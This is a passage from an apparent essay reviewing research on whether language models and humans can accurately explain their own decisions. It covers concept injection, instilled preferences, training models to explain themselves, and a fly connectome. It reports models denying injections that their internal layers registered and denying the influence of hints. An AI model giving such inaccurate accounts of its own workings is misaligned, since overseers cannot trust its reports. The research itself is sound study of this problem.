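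He tested nine Claude models with 50 words. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, succeeding about 20% of the time when he injected the pattern about two-thirds of the way through the network and at the right strength. A trial counted as a success only if the model claimed to detect a thought before writing the word, and identified the thought correctly. If the model had already written the word, it could have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the standard models claimed to detect one. Injections also didn't make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often to unrelated questions where the right answer was no.

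Most trials failed, in several ways. After an injection of "ocean", a model denied detecting anything but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had influenced its writing without being reported. In another trial, the model denied detecting a thought, wrote "amphitheaters" in the middle of a sentence, and then said that something was odd. It seems to have discovered the thought from its own words, as Bem thought people often do. Strong injections made the models write about the concept without answering the question, or produce gibberish.

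Successful answers often included details that nobody could check, such as a thought feeling "overly intense". Lindsey warns that the models may have made these up. Opus 4.1 also did much worse when it wasn't told about injections. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested it had noticed the injected concept.

One of his experiments resembles the swapped photographs. He wrote an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into the conversation as if it were the model's own reply, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. Opus 4.1 normally called the word an accident. But if he also injected the concept of bread into its activations from before the reply, it tended to say it had meant the word. So its answer depended partly on its earlier activations, not just on whether the word suited the conversation. This is good evidence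 of a link between an internal state and a self-explanation, though here the link led the model to claim a word it had not produced.

### Noticing that something is wrong

A model could detect that its activations were unusual without identifying what had been added. It might then name the right concept only because the injection still made it more likely to write about that concept. Lederman and Mahowald tested this possibility with 821 concepts on two large models that anyone can download, excluding garbled or off-topic answers.

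| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed to detect an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% | 31.7% |
| Named the right concept, at the best layer for naming | 13.9% | 12.9% |
| False alarms without an injection | 0 of 30 | 0 of 50 |
| Wrong guesses that were "apple" | 75% | 21% |

The models' wrong guesses were mostly common, concrete words, whatever concept the researchers had injected. If the models had vague information about the concept, their wrong guesses should have been related to it, as someone who half-hears "trumpet" might guess "trombone". When the researchers put the injected word into the conversation as the model's previous reply, correct naming increased more than detection did. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, correct naming fell sharply. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that detecting an injection and naming it are separate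 processes, and compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people.

Some of the detections may not have been real. In many layers, an injection made a model just as likely to answer yes when asked whether a different model had received one. Even with a layer and strength at which this bias was low, Qwen answered 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It answered yes more often when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so it was somewhat sensitive to the injection, but the detection rates overstate how much.

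The models' denials were misleading too. The researchers used standard methods for reading intermediate layers to estimate how strongly a model leaned towards "yes" before it answered. When the models denied an injection, the middle layers often favoured "yes" over "no" 10 to 1,000 times as much as they did without an injection, and later layers suppressed this tendency. In the experiments with swapped photographs, people's pupils likewise widened after swaps they did not mention. An answer can therefore lack information that the rest of the system has registered.

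*Can LLMs Introspect?* questions even whether models detect injections. In the original experiment, every injection trial was also unusual, so a model could succeed by noticing anything odd. The researchers added trials in which they left the activations alone and wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. When Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had to choose between "injection" and "nothing", they often called these trials injections. Given a third option for a manipulated prompt, they still couldn't tell the two manipulations apart.

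These results show that the models' reports are less specific than they sound. "I detect an injected thought" may mean only that something is unusual. The results do not show that the models lack access to their internal states, and *Can LLMs Introspect?* does not claim that they do. Someone may know that she keeps thinking about bread without knowing why. The girl who laughed when doctors stimulated her brain knew that she was amused, but not that a current had caused it.

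*Can LLMs Introspect?* also sets a stricter condition for introspection, that the system must represent its own state as a state. A rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would be reliable, but it would not meet this condition. It would still do quite well by the standard of grounding, as a fuel gauge does. Researchers who disagree about whether models introspect are sometimes applying different standards to the same evidence.

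### Two copies of one model

Injections create a situation that models never otherwise encounter, and detecting one is not the same as explaining a choice. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) returned to instilled preferences and looked for the parts of the network that produced the choices and the reports.

They trained Qwen3-32B, a 64-layer model, on the choices of 100 characters with random preferences, as in the earlier study. They left the original weights unchanged and trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights in each layer, which they could later remove piece by piece. They never trained the model to report its preferences. They saved copies of the model during training, and two of these turned out to be very useful.

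| Correlation between | Copy saved after 1,000 steps | Copy saved after 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weights fitted to choices and intended weights | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| Weights fitted to choices and reported weights | 0.25 | 0.83 |

Both copies of the model chose well, but only the later one described its choices accurately. Researchers can rarely isolate such a difference in people, because two people who describe themselves with different accuracy also differ in many other ways.

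To find where each copy stored its preferences, Atkinson and colleagues removed the adapter from more and more layers, first from the beginning of the network and then from the end. The later copy lost its preferences about five or six layers earlier in the network than the early copy. The researchers suggest that a language model already has machinery for putting information into words, and that a preference must be stored early enough for this machinery to use it. A preference stored in later layers could still influence the choice but would not reach the process that produces the report.

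They tested this idea by controlling where a smaller model, with 40 layers, could store what it learned. When they trained all its layers, it never learned to report its preferences accurately. Its reports were much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers. When they trained only later layers, its reports were unrelated to its choices or tended to contradict them. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of the two copies, because the researchers changed the location themselves. They still don't know why the larger model's preferences moved to earlier layers as training continued.

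The early copy may also have been able to report its preferences more accurately than it did. Normally the models had to give the numbers immediately. When Atkinson and colleagues let them write out some reasoning first, the reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training. The model may have worked through some hypothetical choices and inferred its preferences from them. The researchers did not test this explanation, and they ran the comparison only once.

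### Comparing the parts used for deciding and reporting

If the report uses the same stored preference as the choice, the same parts of the network should matter for both. To check this, Atkinson and colleagues took characters that neither copy had seen and trained a second, very small adapter for each character, once on the early copy and once on the later copy, using the same data. They kept 32 pairs in which both models chose well but only the one built on the later copy reported its preferences accurately.

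There were too many parts to switch off one at a time to find the important ones, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates the effect of switching off each part. They turned the whole small adapter up from off to on, stopping at seven points. At each point, they calculated how much a tiny change in each part's contribution would alter the model's output, and multiplied this by the size of the contribution. A part's score is the average of its seven results. A hiker could similarly estimate how much a path climbs by measuring its slope in several places and multiplying the average by the path's length.

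This produced one list of scores for deciding and another for reporting, and the researchers measured how similar the two lists were. Suppose a network had three parts, which scored 4, 1 and 0 for deciding. The similarity would be 0.94 if they scored 3, 2 and 0 for reporting, but 0.06 if they scored 0, 1 and 4.

The average similarity was 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that did not. In the accurate models, layer 38 mattered most for both tasks. In the inaccurate ones, layer 38 mattered most for reporting but layer 49 mattered most for deciding. Researchers can make this comparison without understanding a report or checking whether it is true, so a similar test could be useful for reports that nobody can verify in any other way.

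The scores are only estimates, so Atkinson and colleagues also intervened directly. They ranked the pieces of each small adapter by their scores on one task, switched on only the top few, and tested the model on the other task. In the accurate models, they needed 8 to 12 times fewer pieces to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. This is evidence against the simplest form of bypassing, in which training creates a preference and a description of it in unrelated parts of the network.

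The results have several weaknesses:

- The similarity scores of the two groups overlap. A high score is good evidence that a model's reports are accurate, but a low score means little, so the method can't reliably judge a single model.
- All the accurate models were built on the later copy and all the inaccurate ones on the early copy. The later copy may simply reuse the same parts for all sorts of tasks. Looking for the same pattern across 100 characters within the early copy, the researchers found a correlation of only 0.197 between similarity and accuracy, barely distinguishable from zero.
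- The preferences were simple weighted sums of five attributes, and the comparison of scores used only one model. In a second family of models, Gemma 4, a model that reported accurately also stored its preferences early, but its accuracy did not lag behind its choices during training.

It is also unclear what the shared parts show. When the researchers asked for a report, the model had no recent decision to look back on. The choice and the report were separate uses of the same stored preference. Such a report can be based on a preference without showing what happened in any particular decision.

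Some of the accurate models had low similarity scores. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that these models may be confabulating explanations that happen to be right, a possibility Bortolotti allows for in people. But the method is too imprecise to identify such a model with confidence.

### Training models to explain their computations

Language models may explain themselves poorly partly because most are not trained to describe what goes on inside them. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models on tens of thousands of examples, with correct answers taken from experiments on the network.

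They asked three kinds of question. The first was what a pattern of activations responds to, such as the names of cities. The second was how replacing some of the activations would change the model's output. For example, if a model completing "Paris is the capital of" receives activations from a sentence about Rome, will it still answer "France"? The third was whether removing a hint would change the model's answer to a multiple-choice question.

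The observer control was a different model trained to answer the same questions about the first one. The table shows how often each model gave exactly the right answer about Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Replaced activations | Removed hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The untrained model said only 8.6% of the time that removing the hint would change its answer, although the researchers had chosen the questions so that removing the hint would change the answer about half the time. It denied the influence of hints much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers denied the influence of position. The trained model did far better and also beat an observer that had learned from the same examples.

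Li and colleagues take this advantage as evidence of privileged access, but another of their results suggests that the explainer doesn't have to be the same model. When the task was to describe patterns of activations in Llama-3.1-8B, a version of that model scored 76.2 out of 100. The closely related Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored at most 74.1. An explainer's success seems to depend on how closely its activations resemble those of the model it explains.

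Another problem is that training changes the model. Li and colleagues always tested explanations of the model as it was before training, so strictly speaking the trained model was describing an earlier version of itself.

### Explanations that follow a change in behaviour

A model that has only memorised facts about its former self should keep giving the same explanations when its behaviour changes. Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens in *Introspective Coupling*. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a hint, using explanations that were correct for the model before training. They also trained it to keep behaving as before, but its behaviour still drifted a little, so some of the explanations it had been trained to give were no longer true.

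In those cases, the model's explanations mostly followed its new behaviour, matching the current model rather than the old one 79% of the time for hints, 82% for moral judgements of people's stories, and 63% for whether it would refuse a request. When the researchers left out the training that kept the model's behaviour steady, that behaviour drifted much further, and the explanations fitted the old model better than the new one. Guo and colleagues think the training examples have to agree fairly well with the model's current behaviour for its explanations to become linked to that behaviour. When they controlled this agreement directly, the link appeared at about 70% agreement, though some of their other results do not fit this account.

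The researchers then trained the model to answer nonsense questions about invented things, without giving it any explanations of those answers. Its explanations of how a hint affected its answers to these questions were correct 90.5% of the time, while those of a model without this training were correct only at the rate expected by chance. The explanations therefore depended on something that learning the new behaviour had changed.

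This is much better evidence of grounding than accuracy alone, and it addresses part of the problem Plunkett and colleagues left open. If the choice training had given the model a matching description, that description would have had to cover the effect of removing a hint, and the model was never asked to explain that effect for the nonsense questions. More plausibly, the model had learned a general way of working out its own answers.

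Guo and colleagues also replaced activations at many points inside the network and measured how far each replacement shifted the answer and how far it shifted the explanation. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89, compared with 0.53 in the model whose explanations lagged behind its behaviour. Some correlation is unsurprising, because the request for an explanation contains the original question, which the network has to process either way. But that applies equally to both models, so it can't account for the difference between them.

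The model learned to give predictions, such as "without the hint, I would have answered B". It could do this by working out its answer to the question without the hint, just as it would if someone asked it that version. The nurse could similarly imagine the job with a longer drive and notice that she would turn it down. That would be a good way to find out whether the drive made a difference, and she wouldn't need to remember or observe how she decided.

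## How far the opacity of brains and of artificial networks is alike

People call both brains and neural networks black boxes, but they may mean any of three things:

- Nobody can observe the parts.
- Researchers can observe the parts but do not understand what they do together.
- The system cannot report its own workings.

All three apply to the nurse, at least partly. Electrodes can record from at most a few thousand of her roughly 86 billion neurons, and a scanner averages over very many. Researchers know what some neurons respond to, but not how neurons produce a decision to change jobs. Her account leaves out most of the process that led to the decision.

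By contrast, anyone with full access to a language model can observe every part of it. Outsiders often lack this access, but only because companies choose to keep the weights of many models secret. Even with full access, the parts are hard to understand. Barez and colleagues point out that engineers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, and they call the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it the "interpretability gap". Models' descriptions of their own workings are also poor without suitable training.

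A system can be opaque in one way and not in another. Engineers understand a pocket calculator completely, but it can't report anything about itself. A nurse can say that she is thinking about her rent, although nobody could find that thought by examining her neurons. So even if brains and networks are both hard to understand, they may differ in how well they explain themselves.

For research on self-explanation, the practical differences are large.

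| | Human brain | Language model, with full access |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of recording | A tiny sample of neurons, or averages over many | Every activation |
| Precision of intervention | Currents and magnetic pulses affect many neurons at once | Any single number |
| Exact repetition from the same state | Impossible | Possible, if researchers also fix the random numbers used to pick words |
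| Copying | Impossible | Easy |
| Training history | Mostly unrecorded | Developers can record all of it, though they seldom publish it |
| Shared language of report | Learned from people with similar brains and bodies | Learned from text written by people |

People have the advantage only in the last row. A child learns the word "tired" from adults who can see her yawning and have been tired themselves, whereas a model learns it from the writing of people who are built quite differently from it. Even if a model has a state it could report, there may be no ordinary word for that state, and the nearest human word may be misleading.

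### A complete map of a small brain

Researchers have come much closer to observing every part of the brain in fruit flies. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million chemical synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to each other, in one adult female. Software traced each neuron through electron microscope images of very thin slices of the brain, and scientists and volunteers corrected its mistakes. The map also includes each neuron's type and a prediction of the chemical it releases, which suggests whether it excites or inhibits other neurons.

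The map shows which neurons can influence each other directly, but it contains no activity. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, tested how much of the fly's behaviour the wiring could explain by turning it into a simulation. Each simulated neuron has a voltage that gradually leaks away. When one neuron fires, the voltage of a neuron it connects to changes by

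*W* × *n* × *s*,

where *n* is the number of synapses from the first neuron to the second, and *s* is +1 if the first neuron excites others and −1 if it inhibits them. A neuron fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and the voltage then resets. *W*, the effect of a single synapse, was the model's only free parameter. The other settings came from earlier research.

In the simulation, activating the sugar-sensing neurons also activated a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, the fly's feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only 1 of 100 runs after the researchers shuffled the connection strengths. They then activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, first in the simulation and then in living flies genetically altered to make those neurons respond to light.

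| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies did not |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted extension | 10 types | 1 type |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 types | 91 types |

The model was right for 95% of the types, but always predicting "no extension" would have been right for 87%. Its positive predictions are more impressive, because 10 of the 11 were correct when only 14 of the 106 types had the effect.

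The model's mistakes show what a wiring diagram leaves out. One type of neuron, called Phantom, makes flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted that it would not. Phantom seems to inhibit a second neuron that normally holds back a third. In the model, every neuron is silent until something excites it, so inhibiting the second neuron could not release the third. The model also failed to predict the effects of another type, Usnea. When the researchers disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the effect resembled that of silencing the whole neuron. Neuropeptides are chemical messengers that can change how other neurons behave, and the model doesn't include them.

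A map of one fly's brain also doesn't fully describe another's. *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* compared this map with an earlier one of part of another fly's brain. Connections with more than ten synapses were highly consistent, but connection strengths varied a surprising amount, both between flies and within each brain. The most common type of neuron in a region needed for learning and memory was almost twice as numerous in one fly as in the other. Differences like these could matter a great deal for explaining an individual's choice.

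Suppose researchers had a similar map of the nurse's brain, which has about 600,000 times as many neurons. It would show which regions could pass information to those that control speech. But her decision was an episode of brain activity, and the map would record only the lasting changes, if any, that it left in her synapses. Shiu and colleagues also knew from earlier experiments which neurons detect sugar and which one lifts the proboscis, whereas nobody knows which neurons represent "more interesting work".

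A language model's weights supply much of what the fly map lacks, including the exact strength of every connection. Researchers also know the exact rule each unit follows, so they can run the network without guessing at missing chemistry. As with the microprocessor, they still have to work out what the network computes.

### What carries over from networks to brains

Research methods carry over best between networks and brains. According to Barez and colleagues, researchers in the late 2010s catalogued a lot of information that they could extract from networks' activations, such as a word's grammatical category. This raised the same problem as decoding salary from the nurse's brain, because a system can contain information without using it. Researchers can test a solution on a network, where they can alter the activations and check the result, before they rely on it in patients. For example,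 they might look for brain sites that matter both for choosing a job and for explaining the choice, as Atkinson and colleagues did with parts of a network.

Findings about brains sometimes also hold for artificial networks. Barez and colleagues describe image-trained networks in which early layers detected edges and later layers responded to more complex patterns. Physiologists had already found a broadly similar progression in the visual systems of cats and monkeys. The networks did not learn it from a description of the brain, so the similarity suggests that this is a good way to process images.

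Similarities in self-explanation are much weaker evidence, because models learn to explain themselves from human writing. When a model denies that a hint influenced it, as shoppers denied the influence of position, it may only be repeating the way people talk about their choices. If so, the similarity doesn't show that any system that explains itself will tend to make this mistake. Models' successes are no easier to generalise to people, because the models that Li and colleagues trained had thousands of correct answers to learn from, and the nurse gets no comparable feedback about what caused her decisions.

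The systems also differ in structure. A language model processes each word in a fixed series of layers, and the whole conversation remains available to it. Activity in the brain loops continuously between regions, and the nurse can't reread her thoughts from last week. Atkinson and colleagues found that a model reported its preferences accurately only if it stored them early enough in the network. Researchers can't look for the same layers in the nurse, but they can test the related hypothesis that people are less likely to report information that affects a decision at a late stage.

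The philosopher Daria Zakharova sees a more basic difference. In *Missing the Subject*, she argues that a language model's reports would not be introspection even if they were reliable, because the model has no lasting subject whose states they describe. Each step of a conversation is a separate computation, and successive steps may run in different data centres. She also thinks that people can't be mistaken about whose states they are introspecting. If the nurse feels tense, she can't be right that somebody is tense but wrong that it is her.

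Zakharova says that models can make this mistake because their reports rest on public text. In one study, a model estimated its own "temperature", a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. It could have inferred the temperature from text it had already written, and could have judged another system's text in the same way. This objection is strong when the evidence is in the conversation, but weaker for injected concepts and instilled preferences, which the conversation doesn't reveal. A report of one of these could be grounded even if Zakharova is right that no lasting subject made it.

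### The missing observer

Researchers who study models have not always adopted the best controls from research on people. Nisbett and Wilson's argument depended on the finding that outsiders who guessed people's answers were as accurate as the people themselves. Some critics complain that experiments on models often cite the human errors but only compare a model's reports with the truth, without testing outsiders. A model that correctly predicts 70% of its own choices is less impressive if a stranger who has read its past conversations also gets 70% right.

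The complaint doesn't apply to all of this research. Li and colleagues compared each model with another model trained to explain it. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, a simple classifier did as well as a model that had seemed to read its own activations. The control is also less important for concept injection, because an outsider who reads the conversation up to the model's answer has no information about which concept the researchers injected.

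A control using an outside observer would be more useful in studies of preferences. Plunkett and colleagues compared their trained models with the original models, which had only general beliefs to go on, like Nisbett and Bellows's observers. A stronger control, closer to the one Morris and colleagues used, would be a second model that reads the same 50 of Macbeth's choices as the first and estimates how much he values each attribute. If its estimates were as accurate as the first model's reports, those reports would not be evidence of privileged access, though they might still be grounded.

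Researchers could set a harder test for a system that keeps memories between conversations. They would ask it to predict its choices a week ahead, and give observers more of its past conversations than it has itself. They would also have to keep the prediction out of the system's memory, because otherwise it might simply act on it. Nobody can keep the nurse from remembering what she said. Some philosophers think people's explanations deserve more trust than a machine's because people tend to act on what they have said.

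### Do people ask too much of machines?

Suppose the nurse's hospital uses a program to sort job applications, and a regulator wants to know how it works inside. When the nurse's manager turns someone down, it is usually enough for her to say that the applicant lacked experience, and nobody asks to scan her brain. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that demanding to see a program's inner workings holds machines to an unrealistically high standard, based on an exaggerated idea of how transparent people are. They think machines should also explain their decisions the way people do, for instance by listing the factors that counted and how much weight each had. They would accept a stricter standard for machines that could be far more accurate and less biased than people.

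People seem to demand less transparency from human decision-makers than from algorithms, as Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) found in three experiments. According to The Psychologist, the team thinks this is because people wrongly believe they understand how humans decide. If so, people have a bad reason for asking more of machines, though there may still be good reasons to do so.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill is willing to grant that people are no more transparent than machines, but he thinks their hidden processes are more stable, more uniform and safer. A prejudiced manager will probably discriminate in familiar ways, whereas a program may do so in ways that nobody has thought to look for. Hill's argument requires people's behaviour to be fairly predictable, even if their explanations are inaccurate. The evidence that behaviour is predictable is mixed.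 Observers in the word-pair study could predict what students would say had influenced them, but not what really had. The consequence was minor, though, since the unexpected influence only led some students to name a different detergent.

Other philosophers argue that we should ask more of machines because we can inspect and change their designs. In 2018 a Boeing 737 Max crashed in Indonesia, killing 189 people, after a faulty sensor led its software to keep pushing the nose down. Investigators had to find out that the software relied on a single sensor before engineers could change the design. Saying that the software "believed" the nose was too high would have explained little. But programmers had written that software rule by rule, whereas a trained network consists of billions of numbers that several incompatible explanations may fit. The argument therefore justifies demanding access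 to a network and permission to test it, but perhaps nobody can fully explain how the network works.

Another argument is that giving a reason can change how someone acts later. If the manager says she turned down an applicant for lack of experience, and a week later hires someone with none, her colleagues can ask her to justify herself. To avoid this, she may start following the rule she stated. Moran claims that such statements express a commitment, and on this argument the commitment also changes what people do. So even if her reason was false when she gave it, it may become a good guide to her later decisions.

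Programs that explain other programs often don't change how those programs make decisions. A common type makes small changes to an applicant's details, records how the decision changes, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, much as psychologists fit weights to the nurse's choices of flat. If it attributes a decision to age when the other program used something correlated with age, the other program doesn't start using age as a result, and the explanation stays wrong until someone corrects it.

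Language models don't fit this contrast neatly. A model's explanation can affect its next answer in the same conversation, because the model processes the earlier text before answering. But in a new conversation, a model without stored memories has no record of the explanation. This is one practical consequence of the lack of continuity that Zakharova describes.

It is also unclear how much the reasons people give affect their later choices and opinions. In some choice-blindness studies, people who had explained a choice they hadn't actually made tended to choose that option later. Altered political answers still affected people's opinions a week afterwards, especially if they had given reasons for them. But the effect Taya and colleagues found was no longer clear after two weeks.

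Cash and Oppenheimer's study of homes also tests whether stating reasons makes people follow them more closely. The weights that people stated predicted the next day's choices almost as well as the fitted weights did, so people's reasons were a good guide to their later conduct. But the stated weights did not predict the second day's choices better than the first day's, as they should have if stating them had made people follow them more closely. However, the participants were choosing between imaginary homes and nobody would have criticised them for being inconsistent, so a manager whose colleagues remember what she said may behave differently.

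Defenders of human reasons also point out that people seldom accuse each other of acting against their stated reasons, but this is weak evidence that people follow those reasons. Nobody in everyday life would notice mismatches like those Cash and Oppenheimer found without a record of the choices and a way to analyse it.

The evidence also suggests that Zerilli and colleagues are too pessimistic about people. In the study by Morris and colleagues, people choosing between homes knew better than observers how much weight they gave each feature. But most of them were partly wrong about the method they used to choose, and the choices were about rooms and rent. A manager put off by an applicant's accent is more like the people in Carlson and colleagues' experiments who misreported motives that fell short of their own standards. Accurate explanations matter most for decisions like the manager's.

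Even if the manager applies her rule consistently from now on, the applicant she turned down still doesn't know whether experience decided his case. If the program had rejected him, the hospital could run it again with two more years of experience on his form and everything else unchanged. The hospital can't return the manager to the moment before she read the form. It could send her many invented applications that differ only in experience and learn how much experience usually matters to her, but that wouldn't show whether it made the difference for him.
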